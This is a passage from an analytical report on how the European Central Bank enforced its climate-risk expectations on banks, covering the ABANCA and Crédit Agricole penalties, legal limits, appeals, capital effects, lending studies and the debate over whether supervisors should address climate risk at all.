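If the bank missed a date in its letter, the ECB could adopt a binding decision. In both cases that ended in a penalty, this decision ordered the bank to complete specific work by a new date, with a penalty for each day it was late. Escalating therefore also gave the bank more time, because the original date had already passed. Elderson acknowledged in February 2026 that issuing formal decisions had meant extending the deadlines.

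Once the new date has passed, the ECB counts the full days until the bank complies. Suppose a bank's assessment is due on 31 March, and it hands in a version without any of its property loans on 20 April and a complete one on 15 May. If the first version does not meet the requirement, the bank has been in breach for 44 full days, from 1 April to 14 May. At an invented rate of €5,000 a day, it would owe €220,000. A bank that hands in poor work by the deadline has still not complied.

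The payments can accrue for up to six months, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026). After the breach, the ECB adopts a second decision that imposes the penalty and sets the total.

The same steps apply beyond climate. Elderson described them when Bloomberg asked him about banks that cannot compile reliable data on their own risks, a weakness the ECB has complained about for years. He said too many banks were still behind, but penalties were "neither imminent nor excluded".

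### Thirty-two decisions

Of the 32 formal decisions that Elderson counted in February 2026, 22 concerned the first deadline, for the materiality assessment. Another nine concerned the second deadline, for strategy, governance and risk management, and one concerned the third, for stress tests and internal capital. The ECB issued the decisions in waves, so earlier counts are lower, with 22 after the first wave and 31 after the second.

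Twenty of the 22 banks in the first wave delivered within the extra time, which Elderson took as evidence that "proportionate escalation works". It is reasonable evidence, because all 22 had already failed to produce an adequate assessment after two years of guidance and feedback, and so many of them would probably not have caught up within months without the order. But there is no comparison group. The banks got more time as well as a threat, and a bank that had nearly finished its assessment might have met the new date anyway.

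The small numbers for the second and third deadlines are harder to interpret. Banks may have worked harder after seeing what happened in the first wave. The ECB was also still assessing the later work in February 2026, so more decisions could follow. The later requirements may also be harder to enforce. A supervisor can see fairly easily whether a materiality assessment leaves out the mortgage book, but it is more difficult to show that a bank has failed to make climate part of its strategy, because almost any bank can point to some progress.

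The third deadline is the most puzzling. It had led to only one decision by February, yet Elderson said in October 2026 that most banks' internal capital assessments still left out some of the climate and nature risks that the banks themselves considered material.

### ABANCA and Crédit Agricole

ABANCA, a bank based in Galicia in north-western Spain, was the first to pay a penalty. On 1 December 2023 the ECB adopted a decision with several requirements. One of them, a materiality assessment, required ABANCA to better identify the material climate and environmental risks to which it "is or might be exposed", a phrase that closely follows Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive. ABANCA had until 31 March 2024 and was 65 full days late. On 10 November 2025 the ECB (2025) announced a penalty of €187,650 for failing to meet this one requirement.

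The ECB next penalised Crédit Agricole, one of the largest banks in Europe. According to ESG Post's *ECB imposes €7.55m penalty on Crédit Agricole S.A. over climate risk breach*, an ECB decision of 8 February 2024 also required this bank to strengthen its materiality assessment, by 31 May 2024. Crédit Agricole was 75 full days late, and in early 2026 the ECB imposed a penalty of €7,551,050.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
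|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| New deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Time allowed | 121 days | 113 days |
| Full days late | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Penalty per day | about €2,887 | about €100,681 |

The two banks had similar orders, similar amounts of time and similar delays, yet Crédit Agricole paid about 35 times as much per day. The ECB says it sets the amount by considering how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the bank's daily turnover. Crédit Agricole is far larger than ABANCA, so turnover must explain much of the difference. But the ECB did not explain how it weighed the three factors, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also considered Crédit Agricole's breach more serious.

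*7,5 mln euro za opóźnienie*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, describes the Crédit Agricole penalty as the ECB's second over climate risk. The ECB seems not to have imposed a third by the autumn of 2026, but it may be too early to draw conclusions from that. If ABANCA's 65 days ran without a break, they ended in early June 2024, 17 months before the ECB announced the penalty. Crédit Agricole waited about as long for its announcement. At that pace, a bank that missed an extended deadline in the middle of 2025 might not learn what it owes until the end of 2026 or later.

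### How high the daily penalty can go

The ECB can impose these penalties under Article 18(7) of Regulation 1024/2013, the law that made it a bank supervisor. If a bank breaches an ECB decision, the article lets the ECB impose sanctions under an older law, Council Regulation 2532/98, which sets limits on them.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq put the limit at €10,000 a day for up to six months, citing Article 2(1)(b) of the older regulation. That limit cannot have applied to Crédit Agricole, because 75 days at €10,000 a day comes to only €750,000, about a tenth of what the ECB imposed.

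The Council adopted the regulation in 1998, long before the ECB supervised banks, so that the ECB could penalise firms that broke its rules on matters such as minimum reserves and statistical reporting. The €10,000 limit applies to those breaches. In 2015, after the ECB had become a supervisor, the Council added separate limits for breaches of supervisory decisions. Article 4a now allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach, again for no more than six months. ABANCA's penalty of €2,887 a day was within both limits, so the confusion became obvious only with the second case.

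Both penalties were far below the ceiling. Crédit Agricole S.A., the listed company on which the ECB imposed the penalty, had revenue of about €25 billion in 2023, or €68 million a day, so the 5% ceiling was €3.4 million a day. The bank paid about 0.15% of its daily revenue for each day of delay, roughly a thirtieth of the maximum. At the maximum rate, 75 days would have cost it more than €250 million. ABANCA's revenue is more than €1 billion a year, or at least €2.7 million a day, so it paid at most about 0.1%. These revenue figures are net of the interest that the banks pay out. Turnover that included all the interest they receive would be higher, and the percentages would be lower.

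Crédit Agricole's total penalty was therefore less than three hours of its revenue, and ABANCA's was less than two. A bank that considered only the money might well have chosen to miss the deadline. If a consultant costs €1,000 a day, ABANCA's daily penalty would pay for fewer than three consultants, and a large materiality assessment could easily need more.

Banks probably worried more about publicity and their standing with supervisors than about the money. The ECB publicly named both banks it penalised, and the news reached customers and investors unfamiliar with materiality assessments. A bank that defies a legal order can also expect harsher treatment from the supervisors who score its management every year. The ECB had the power to impose larger penalties too, since it used only a small part of what the law allows. These pressures may explain why 20 banks met their new deadlines before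 the ECB had imposed any climate penalty.

The ECB can also impose ordinary fines for past breaches. According to the Mondaq article, it can fine a bank that breaks EU law intentionally or through negligence up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice the profit it gained or the loss it avoided. The profit from not assessing flood risk would be hard to calculate. A daily penalty avoids this problem because it depends mainly on the number of days and the bank's turnover, which are both known.

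A daily penalty is meant to make a bank comply, but by the time the ECB fixed the two amounts, both breaches had been over for more than a year. The payments could no longer change what either bank did about its assessment, though they could still show other banks that the ECB carries out its threats.

### What the ECB penalised

The ECB said ABANCA had not "sufficiently" assessed and documented which climate and environmental risks were material to it. It did not claim that the bank had lost money or had underestimated flood losses by a specific amount. It made the same kind of complaint about Crédit Agricole.

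Suppose a bank studies its mortgages carefully, writes down its assumptions and concludes that flood risk is immaterial. Two years later a flood costs it €60 million. A second bank misses the deadline for its assessment in the ECB's binding decision, and no flood comes. Only the second bank has to pay a penalty. This is the only sensible arrangement when nobody can say what the right estimate was, though it may look unfair. A single flood, or a year without one, is too little evidence to show that the first bank's estimate was wrong or that the second bank's ignorance was harmless.

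A missing or inadequate assessment is also much easier for the ECB to prove than a wrong estimate. To penalise a wrong estimate, the ECB would have to produce a better one and defend it, which it could not do for most climate risks. For a missing or inadequate assessment, it has to show that it had issued an order, that the deadline had passed and that the bank's work did not meet the order. Only the last point requires judgement, because someone has to decide how thorough an assessment must be.

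Crédit Agricole objected on this point. Space Daily reports that the bank expressed its "incomprehension" at the ECB's decision and said the penalty related to only a small part of its work. The bank added that climate risk was "immaterial at the Credit Agricole group level" and that its models naturally took such risks into account. It said it had missed the deadline because answering in the detail the ECB wanted "required extensive work".

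The claim that the risk is immaterial does not answer the ECB, because the assessment is supposed to establish whether the risk is material. The ECB had good reason to insist on the assessment, given how poorly banks had supported such claims in 2022. A risk that is small for the group could also be serious for a subsidiary. A loss of €100 million would hardly be noticeable in a group with Crédit Agricole's revenue, but it could badly damage a subsidiary that lends in one region or to one industry.

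None of this shows that Crédit Agricole's conclusion was wrong. The group lends to millions of households and companies across many countries, so it is well protected against any single flood, and its climate risk may be small over its planning period.

The bank's point about detail deserves more sympathy. More detail costs more money, and if the risk is as small as Crédit Agricole says, much of that money is wasted. A bank might rate its corporate loans by industry and country in a few weeks, but need months to locate every borrower's factories. At some point more detail isn't worth the effort, and there is no agreed way to decide where that point is. The ECB can fairly answer that the bank had already been late once and was under a legal order with a deadline. If the order asked for too much, Crédit Agricole could have contested it when it arrived.

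Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the ECB announced the dates and amounts but not which risks or loans the assessments had left out. Other banks would have learned more from a paragraph on these omissions than from the amounts. They know the ECB will penalise an insufficient assessment, but must guess from its published good practices what a sufficient one looks like.

### Review and appeal

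A bank can challenge the original order, the later penalty or both. It can first apply, within a month, for an internal review by the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five independent experts. The panel checks whether the decision followed the proper procedure and complied with the law, then gives a non-binding opinion. The ECB can keep, change or withdraw its decision.

This review is optional, and a bank can instead go straight to the EU courts within two months under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court hears the case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Jones Day considers the threshold for a successful challenge high, but suggests that a bank that intends to sue can use the internal review to test its arguments and find out what evidence the ECB relies on.

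The threshold is high because the courts leave complex judgements about a bank's risks largely to the ECB. They check that the ECB got its facts right, considered all the relevant evidence, gave reasons, followed the procedure and reached a conclusion that is not plainly wrong, but they do not substitute their own judgement.

The Court of Justice enforced this limit in a case brought by Crédit Lyonnais, a subsidiary of Crédit Agricole. The bank wanted to exclude certain state-guaranteed savings from a ratio that compares its capital with its total exposures, but the ECB let it exclude only part of them. The General Court sided with the bank in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2023 because the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of the risk with its own.

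In a dispute over a materiality assessment, a court might examine whether the bank had left out its property loans, as the ECB claimed, and whether the ECB had read the bank's explanation. It would be unlikely to decide how many borrowers would default after a flood. A supervisor can therefore win without a reliable estimate of the risk, as long as its criticism of the bank's work is accurate and well explained.

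The courts are stricter about explanations. In 2020 the General Court annulled fines that the ECB had imposed on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries in an unrelated matter, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it set the amounts. For the climate penalties, the public knows the three factors but not the calculation. If the decisions themselves give no more detail, the banks would have a better chance of challenging the amount than the finding that their assessments were inadequate.

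Jones Day points out a further difficulty for banks that want to argue that a climate order turns the ECB's non-binding advice into law. They have to challenge a decision that formally rests on the Capital Requirements Directive, and they need to have collected evidence and raised their objections early. A bank that does not challenge the original order will struggle to argue, when the penalty comes a year or two later, that the order was unlawful.

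It is unclear whether either bank challenged its penalty in court. In its public response, as reported by Space Daily, Crédit Agricole disputed the importance of the matter and did not mention an appeal. For a bank of its size, a lawsuit that kept the subject in the news for years could easily be worse than losing €7.5 million. If neither bank sued, no court has yet had to decide how thorough a climate assessment must be.

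### Too slow or proportionate?

The first penalty came almost five years after the guide, and it concerned only the first of the three deadlines. Bloomberg's interviewer told Elderson that the process seemed very long. He replied that managing these risks was new, banks needed time to build expertise, and the data were hard to get. The ECB had increased the pressure in proportion, and only two banks had needed a penalty.

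This defence is in some tension with the ECB's position in 2020 that its expectations rested on existing law. If they did, a bank with no assessment in 2021 was probably already breaching a legal duty, and the ECB let the breach continue for years. A supervisor can reasonably give banks time to learn how to fulfil an old duty in a new area, but doing so is a choice, and it could have given them less time.

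Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, made a more general case for supervisors to act sooner in a May 2026 speech to European supervisors, *The quest for supervisory effectiveness*. He recalled that the banks that failed or nearly failed in March 2023 had met their capital requirements. Their underlying problems were poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models. According to a summary by Starling Insights, he argued that supervisors who find such weaknesses hesitate to escalate and rely on informal tools, which lets banks treat their concerns as mere recommendations.

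Angeloni and Claessens help explain the hesitation. Supervisors run a greater legal and reputational risk when they act on losses that might happen than when they act on losses already in the accounts. A supervisor who penalises a bank over a flood that never comes looks foolish, and climate supervision deals almost entirely with losses that might happen.

Against that background the ECB was fairly bold. It moved from sending letters to issuing orders against about a fifth of its banks, over a risk that had caused few visible losses. Its handling of the first deadline is a counterexample to the criticism that supervisors never get past informal tools.

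The longest stage of the ABANCA case was the period of about 28 months between the guide and the first deadline, in March 2023. The ECB took another eight months to issue its order and gave the bank four months to comply. The bank was two months late, and the ECB announced the penalty 17 months after the breach ended.

Elderson's defence is persuasive for the first of these periods. Banks had to find data and hire people, and an order in 2021 would have demanded work that few of them knew how to do. The defence is weak for the last period, because ABANCA no longer needed time to learn. The delay also weakened the threat of penalties for other banks, since the final deadline for all the expectations passed at the end of 2024 before any bank had paid a penalty for missing the first one.

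Some of those 17 months were unavoidable, since the ECB must let a bank respond to the case against it and be able to defend the amount in court. But the case concerned one document and one date, and the ECB has not explained why it took longer to settle the penalty than to review climate practices at all its banks. Such a delay may do little harm when a risk builds up over decades, but it would matter much more for a risk that changes within months, as the risks from frontier AI can.

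The ECB has since made prompt remediation a priority across its supervision. It set out its plans in August 2026 and devoted a speech to the subject, *Effective supervision through timely remediation*, on 6 October. At the end of 2025, banks had about 12,000 measures outstanding, an average of roughly 100 each (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026, *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*). These measures are corrections that supervisors have asked for, and they range from trivial to very serious. With so many open at once, supervisors can't pursue each one firmly, and a bank can always say that it is busy with another.

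The ECB's answer is to pursue fewer weaknesses and, where necessary, use stronger tools on the important ones. In 2025 it closed 1,200 more measures than it created, and by August 2026 the number of open measures had fallen by a further 600. It planned to begin a one-off review of the remaining measures in October 2026. Supervisors would consider how severe and how old each finding is, how much it matters for the bank's safety, and whether they are likely to need to intervene again. They could then drop the less relevant findings or simplify the follow-up.

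This should make escalation faster for the findings that survive. But climate findings could do badly in such a review, because many date from 2022 and are hard to rank. If supervisors take a missing number to mean that a finding matters little, they may classify the finding as low-severity. Banks can close low-severity measures themselves, without sending the ECB any documents, so a gap in a climate assessment could disappear from the list before anyone has checked that the bank filled it.

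## How little climate risk has changed capital requirements

The ECB's letters, orders and penalties made banks do a great deal of work on climate risk. But the programme has had little visible effect on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses in a bad year.

### Two routes to capital

Climate risk can affect capital through a bank's internal capital assessment or through the scores that supervisors give the bank in the yearly review. At the 2025 average of 15.6%, a hypothetical bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €7.8 billion of capital to meet both requirements and guidance. If it had €8.5 billion, it would have €700 million to spare.

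In its internal assessment, the bank estimates that a severe flood would cost it €80 million and assigns that much of its existing capital to the risk. It doesn't have to raise any money, but the board has less capital left to pay out as dividends or to support new loans. The ECB's guidance on internal capital also lets a bank hold no capital against a material risk if it documents a good reason. For instance, if the danger is that customers will withdraw their savings after a flood, the bank needs cash more than capital.

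The other route starts with the supervisors, who might conclude that the bank controls its credit risk poorly because it has no limit on lending in flood zones, and give it a worse score. The ECB might then raise the bank's Pillar 2 requirement. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would require €50 million more capital. The bank could again meet this from its spare capital, which would fall to €650 million. A bank with only €30 million to spare would have to retain more profit, issue shares or lend less.

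A higher requirement may therefore only stop a bank from paying out capital it already has, without adding any more.

Scores are also a blunt way to adjust capital for climate risk, because each one summarises many strengths and weaknesses. If supervisors already rate the bank's control of credit risk at 3 because its loan files are poor, they may discover the missing flood limit and leave the score at 3. The climate weakness then has no effect on capital.

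The ECB could have linked climate risk to capital more directly. It normally takes the results of its stress tests into account when it sets non-binding capital guidance, but it chose not to do so with the 2022 climate test.

### Few banks and unknown amounts

The ECB included the findings of its 2022 thematic review in that year's scores. *ECB urges banks to speed up managing ESG risks*, an analysis by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, took this as a sign that the ECB attached growing importance to climate risk. But the effect on capital was limited. In November 2022 the ECB said that the year's climate exercises had changed the scores of a small number of banks, which in turn changed their Pillar 2 requirements. It did not say how many banks were affected or by how much their capital requirements changed. By contrast, more than 30 banks received binding qualitative requirements in the same round.

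The published averages would not reveal a small increase at a few banks. If the ECB had raised the requirements of ten out of 105 equally sized banks by 0.1 percentage points, the average of about 2.1% would have risen by less than 0.01 points.

Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much climate risk has added to banks' capital requirements, and the increase may have been significant for a few banks. But a large overall effect is unlikely. The ECB said from the start that it did not intend an immediate effect on capital requirements, and it has not announced a separate climate surcharge, although it has imposed surcharges for other weaknesses, such as risky lending to heavily indebted companies.

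Angeloni and Claessens offer a more general explanation. In their view, the yearly review covers the main forms in which risks appear, such as bad loans, but pays only limited and unsystematic attention to the outside developments that cause them, so it mostly misses risks that build up slowly. The ECB's analysis of the financial system as a whole does not fill this gap. The ECB keeps that work separate from supervision, and Angeloni and Claessens found that it covers much the same ground and reaches similar conclusions.

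### What 15% of banks have done

The internal route has also had less effect on capital than the number of new procedures suggests. Elderson (2025), in *From charting the course to staying the course*, told banks and companies that every bank under ECB supervision had now defined key indicators for climate risk and included it in its stress-testing framework. Three years earlier, most banks in the climate stress test had not done so. He added that the vast majority of banks had frameworks "to start quantifying some capital needs".

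A year later, he found that only 15% of banks' internal capital assessments covered all the climate and nature-related risks that the banks themselves considered material. According to Bentzien's report of the speech, banks were trying to take these risks into account, but not as broadly or with as much determination as the problem required.

The 15% includes only banks that had covered everything on their own list. ABN AMRO noted that in 2022, 75% of banks had brought climate into their capital assessments, often on the basis of qualitative judgement, but that figure includes any bank that had made a start. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that banks went backwards.

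Neither figure measures how much capital banks set aside. A bank with four material climate risks might set aside €150 million in total for three of them but not yet have worked out the amount for the fourth. Another bank, also with four, might set aside €10 million for all of them together. Only the second bank would count towards the 15%, although the first has set aside fifteen times as much. A supervisor would want to know both how many risks a bank has covered and how much capital it assigned to each.

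Even so, a low figure is hard to excuse at this point. A bank that has called drought a material risk can at least estimate a range of possible losses, or explain why it needs no capital to cover them.

The review changed banks' procedures far more than their capital. Within about five years, nearly all of them had adopted indicators and stress-testing frameworks for climate risk and made people responsible for it. The ECB has published nothing to suggest a comparable change in capital. Frontier AI developers have no comparable capital buffer, so the procedural changes are the relevant part for their regulators.

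### What happened to lending

Banks could still have become safer without extra capital by lending differently. The most detailed evidence comes from France, where the banking and insurance supervisor ran a climate pilot exercise between July 2020 and April 2021. Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues studied its effect on lending in *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (2024).

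Nine banking groups, which held 85% of the assets in the French banking system, took part in the pilot. They had to simulate three scenarios, which differed mainly in how carbon prices would develop between 2020 and 2050. The exercise also covered physical risk, but it ended up concentrating on transition risk because the banks often did not know the locations of the properties they had financed or of their clients' production sites. No bank could fail the exercise, and the supervisor published no results for individual banks and imposed no capital requirements based on it. This makes the pilot useful for research, because a change in lending afterwards cannot simply be the result of a higher capital charge.

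Fuchs and colleagues combined data on syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks make together, with data on the borrowers' carbon emissions. They compared lending to high and low emitters, and banks that had taken part in the pilot with banks that had not. If both groups of banks had changed their lending in the same way, the cause would probably have been something other than the pilot, such as the pandemic.

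After studying carbon prices, the participating banks increased their lending to companies with high emissions by an estimated 38%, though one might have expected them to lend less. They also charged these companies about 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or €160,000 a year on a €100 million loan. The 38% comes from a comparison between groups, so it does not mean that the nine groups' total lending to high emitters grew by that much.

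Fuchs and colleagues propose information as the explanation. Participating banks discussed climate scenarios and emissions more often in calls with investors, and talked more with borrowers about transition risk. They were also more likely to give high emitters loans with a green purpose or with terms linked to sustainability. On this account, a bank that knows only a steelmaker's emissions may prefer not to lend, but if it understands the company's plans, it can finance a new furnace and charge for the risk.

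The borrowers changed too, mainly in ways that are easy to announce. Compared with borrowers of other banks, they were more likely to have emissions policies, reduction targets and environmentally friendly products, and they used more renewable energy. But neither their total emissions nor the growth of their direct emissions improved, and they did not drop suppliers that harmed the environment. Emissions may fall later, since equipment such as a new furnace takes years to build. Until they do, it is also possible that the companies mostly learned what to tell their banks.

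The researchers tested several other explanations, including the war in Ukraine, the ECB's own climate stress tests and the possibility that banks with a particular interest in climate had chosen to take part. None of them changed the main result. But the study covers only nine large groups in one country, and only loans to companies big enough to borrow from several banks at once. It provides little evidence about mortgages in flood zones or loans to family firms.

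*Transparency and real effects of climate stress tests for banks* (2025) reports different results. It found that the tests it studied had no effect on average. But borrowers with high transition risk at banks with strong climate commitments ended up with less credit, especially long-term credit, and these borrowers' sales and fixed assets grew more slowly. The committed banks shifted towards shorter loans, while the other tested banks shifted towards longer ones. Some borrowers also moved to banks that were less committed and less tightly regulated.

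The two studies therefore disagree on the direction of the effect, even for similar banks. In the French study, banks overall lent more to high emitters, and members of the United Nations Environment Programme's banking network responded more strongly than other banks. In the other study, the committed banks were the ones that lent less to risky borrowers. Differences in the samples or the tests may explain this. The studies don't establish that a climate review leads to a particular change in lending, and neither shows what the ECB's full programme of expectations, deadlines and penalties did.

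### Lending and safety

Even if researchers agreed on what happened to lending, they still would not know whether the banks were safer. A supervisor that wants to protect banks would be as interested in the 16 basis points as in the 38%.

If a bank would lose 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults, an extra 0.16% of interest a year covers a 0.4 percentage point increase in the yearly probability of default, because 40% of 0.4% is 0.16%. If the risk of a sudden carbon tax adds less than that to the steelmaker's probability of default, the bank is charging enough on average. If it adds a full percentage point, the extra interest is less than half of what it should be. The study cannot show which is true, because there is no record of defaults during such a transition.

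The interest rate also covers only the average loss. If the bank increases its loan from €100 million to €138 million, its loss in a default rises from €40 million to €55.2 million, while the extra interest on the larger loan is about €221,000 a year. A bank with many such borrowers might earn the extra interest for a decade and then lose far more in the year a carbon tax takes effect, so it needs capital to absorb that year's losses.

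Cutting the steelmaker's loan would make this bank safer, but if a less tightly regulated bank takes over the loan, the financial system still has the exposure, possibly at a weaker bank. Shorter loans have a similar drawback, because the borrower may run out of money if several banks refuse to renew at the same time.

More lending to high emitters could help the climate but hurt the bank, or help both if the money pays for a successful conversion to cleaner production. Because the ECB's task is to keep banks safe, it must look at the loan terms before counting a rise or fall in this lending as a success.

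### Requiring capital before anyone can measure the risk

Some central banks are considering whether to address climate risk more directly through capital requirements. In September 2026 the Network for Greening the Financial System published an updated guide for supervisors. According to *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026), the guide describes how authorities could require a buffer when a bank's lending to high-emitting industries exceeds a set threshold. They could also require more capital from banks with large mortgage portfolios in areas that flood repeatedly. Non-profit organisations had already called for climate buffers, but no authority has yet introduced a general one.

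The main argument for a system-wide buffer is that many banks can lose money on the same event, whereas a Pillar 2 requirement concerns one bank's situation. If a government suddenly tightens climate policy, or investors quickly mark down coal and oil companies, dozens of banks may take losses in the same month, including some whose own exposure looked modest. A buffer built up beforehand would let them absorb those losses without all cutting lending at once.

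There is also a precautionary argument against waiting. Angeloni and Claessens think that measures introduced only after a risk has emerged are likely to be more expensive, less effective or both. Banks find it hard to raise capital during a crisis, when profits are low and investors are frightened. Capital is also useful even if the supervisor was wrong about the climate.

The objection is that the amount would be arbitrary. Suppose the invented bank has €6 billion of risk-weighted lending to high emitters, and an authority sets the threshold at €5 billion and the buffer at 2%. If the buffer applies only to lending above the threshold, the bank needs €20 million more capital. If it applies to the whole €6 billion once the bank crosses the threshold, the bank needs €120 million more. Supervisors have no record of losses to justify choosing one version over the other, or 2% over 1% or 4%.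 They set other buffers partly by judgement too, but they can usually point to past crises to justify the figure.

A buffer could also count the same risk twice. The ECB treats climate as a driver of existing risks, so a bank that uses its own models may already have raised the risk weight of a €100 million loan from 100% to 125% because of carbon prices. At the 8% minimum, this raises the capital required for the loan from €8 million to €10 million. A 2% buffer on the new risk-weighted amount of €125 million would add €2.5 million, partly for the same risk. This objection is fairly weak for now, because most models cover only the next twelve months and their results barely changed when the ECB tested them for climate risk, but it will become stronger if the models improve.

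Capital is also a poor remedy for bad management. Another €50 million would help a bank absorb losses from floods, but the bank still wouldn't know which of its mortgaged houses are in a flood zone. In 2023, outside experts whom the ECB had asked to assess its yearly review advised it to rely less on capital and make fuller use of qualitative measures against weak governance and business models. Their advice was about supervision in general, but it fits climate risk well because many of the ECB's findings concerned missing data, unassigned responsibilities and missing limits.

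Capital could not absorb some climate losses for long. Angeloni and Claessens point out that many slow-building risks mainly reduce a bank's franchise value, which is the value of its future business. For example, a regional bank whose customers leave a drying valley may never suffer one large loss but still earn less each year until it is no longer viable. The extra chapter they propose for the yearly review would cover such cases. Its findings would inform the ECB's requirements, so some banks could still have to hold more capital.

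Using capital requirements to steer money away from polluters is harder to defend. Fuchs and colleagues cite theoretical work by Oehmke and Opp (2022), who found that higher capital requirements for carbon-intensive loans may not reduce emissions and may make banks more fragile. They can also crowd out green lending, because a bank that needs more capital for its carbon-intensive loans has to cut some lending, and it may cut green loans if those earn less.

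The opposite approach, loosening limits on green loans, can increase a bank's losses. The network's guide includes adjusting loan-to-value limits, which cap a loan as a share of the property's price, as an option for certain green assets. If a bank may lend 90% instead of 80% on an efficient €200,000 house, the loan can rise from €160,000 to €180,000. If the borrower then defaults and the house sells for €150,000, the bank loses €30,000 instead of €10,000. Lower energy bills may make default less likely, but the bank would need evidence of that before treating the larger loan as equally safe.

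The most defensible buffer would apply to exposures that supervisors can check, such as mortgages in places that have flooded repeatedly. The percentage would still be a judgement, but the rule would be public, and an authority could start with a low percentage and adjust it. The buffer could also take account of insurance, which the network wants central banks to monitor. Banks could apply the buffer only once they knew which mortgaged houses were in flood zones, so it would depend on the work that the ECB has spent years demanding.

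## The dispute over whether supervisors should do this at all

The debate about climate buffers assumes that bank supervisors should deal with climate risk. Some economists, lawyers and politicians think supervisors should not, or should do much less than the ECB has done. They argue that climate change is too small or too distant a threat to banks, and that officials can use a risk nobody can measure to pursue other aims in the name of safety. The fullest statements of this view come from the United States and concern its central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), but most of the arguments apply to the ECB too.

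### The case against

The economist John Cochrane argued in March 2021, in *Testimony of John H. Cochrane to US Senate Committee on Banking*, that climate change "poses no measurable risk to the financial system". He said a financial crisis happens when banks as a whole lose so much, so suddenly, that they use up their capital and their short-term lenders run. In his view, even the biggest floods and heatwaves don't cause this, and neither did the change from horses to cars or from typewriters to computers. He accepted that shareholders in oil companies may lose money as the world moves to renewable energy, but argued that Tesla would never have existed in an economy where nobody could take such risks.

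He also thought the losses were too far away for financial regulation, which he said "cannot pretend to look past 5 years or so". He argued that banks failed in 2008 because of mortgages they had made in 2006, and that if they get into trouble in 2100 it will be over investments made in 2095.

Some supporters of climate supervision say sudden climate policy is a greater danger to banks than the weather. Cochrane replied that environmental regulators would have to be remarkably foolish to wipe out industries so abruptly that large banks collapsed. He also asked why supervisors who want to protect banks from bad policy don't worry about tariffs, the break-up of technology companies or new labour laws. He said regulators were largely ignoring bigger dangers, including a worse pandemic, a war over Taiwan, a government debt crisis and a massive cyberattack.

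Cochrane concluded that the real aim was to cut off money for fossil fuels without asking legislators to vote on it. As evidence, he cited the Network for Greening the Financial System, which includes the ECB and whose stated goal is to "mobilize mainstream finance" for the transition to a sustainable economy. He wanted regulators to make banks hold enough capital to absorb shocks of every kind, which not even regulators can foresee.

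His suspicion is harder to dismiss because climate risk is hard to measure. No bank has default records for coal loans in 2040, so an official who simply dislikes coal can call the loans risky and nobody can prove otherwise.

Christina Skinner's 2021 law review article, *Central Banks and Climate Change*, made a more limited objection about what US law allowed the Fed to do. Skinner argued that the Fed could change capital requirements only on firm evidence that carbon-heavy loans were riskier, because a court can strike down an "arbitrary" or "capricious" rule. She doubted that such evidence existed. The Fed could include a climate shock in its stress tests, provided the shock was as severe as a post-war recession, but those tests cover nine quarters and would miss slow changes such as rising seas. Formal orders to banks generally required a demonstrable breach of law.

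Skinner also worried that if the Fed stretched its legal mandate to make the economy greener, a later government might expect it to steer credit towards other causes. The Fed makes decisions on technical grounds, and its independence from politicians rests partly on staying within that mandate.

Yet she did not want the Fed to ignore climate. She recommended that supervisors state their expectations, find out what data they lack and discuss with banks how to design their models, an approach she likened to the ECB's. Supervisors would respond to risks to banks, not try to make the economy greener. Most of what the ECB asked for in 2020 falls within the limits she set. Its later orders and penalties go further than she thought the Fed could go, but they rest on a different law.

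### How well the objection fits the ECB

Some of the ECB's own evidence supports Cochrane on the size of the risk. The losses in its 2022 climate stress test were small compared with those in an ordinary test. The ECB and other EU authorities later found that Fit for 55, the EU's package of laws to cut emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, was unlikely on its own to cause losses that would threaten financial stability (Buch, 2026).

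But Cochrane was writing about the whole financial system, and the ECB supervises individual banks. A regional bank could fail after a flood without causing a financial crisis like that of 2008. Its depositors would still need rescuing, and its supervisor would have to explain why it had not asked the bank about flood risk.

Cochrane's five-year limit also fits short loans better than long ones. His argument holds for a two-year loan to a shipping company, but a mortgage can last 25 years. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2026), Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, testified that in 10 to 15 years it would be impossible to get insurance or a mortgage in certain coastal and fire-prone parts of the United States. Suppose a bank makes a 25-year mortgage of €200,000 at 3% on a house in such a place. After 12 years of regular payments, the family still owes about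 €122,000. If nobody can insure the house or borrow to buy it by then, the bank may have trouble recovering that sum, and the loss would come from a loan it is making today.

His argument about sudden policy changes is less consistent. He thought it absurd to expect governments to do such damage, but he also said that an honest list of the ways Congress or its agencies might plausibly destroy industries "would make good reading". An industry can collapse without bringing down a large bank, but a bank that has lent heavily to one industry has reason to consider how policy might destroy that industry.

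An early published reply to Cochrane was weaker than it needed to be. Schmedders and van der Ploeg (2021) argued that most coal and much oil and gas must stay in the ground, that economists can model tipping points, and that financial regulation could help avoid irreversible climate damage. The first point is about the scale of the problem and doesn't show that a bank will fail. The second relies on economic models more than their record justifies. They concede Cochrane's charge about motives in the third, since they justify bank regulation by what it might do for the climate.

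The ECB's defence is different. Elderson said that supervisors "are not, and do not intend to be, policymakers" on climate and nature (quoted in Green Central Banking, 2024). Sarah Bloom Raskin made a related point about the Fed in *Live the Questions Now* (2024). Powell liked to answer questions about climate risk by saying that climate policy was not the Fed's main role. Raskin agreed, but said this did not answer the question, because the Fed could no more disregard financial risk from climate change than risk from a pandemic or a war. She also called climate change the world's primary financial risk, but her argument does not depend on this much bolder claim, since supervisors have to cover every material risk, however it ranks against others.

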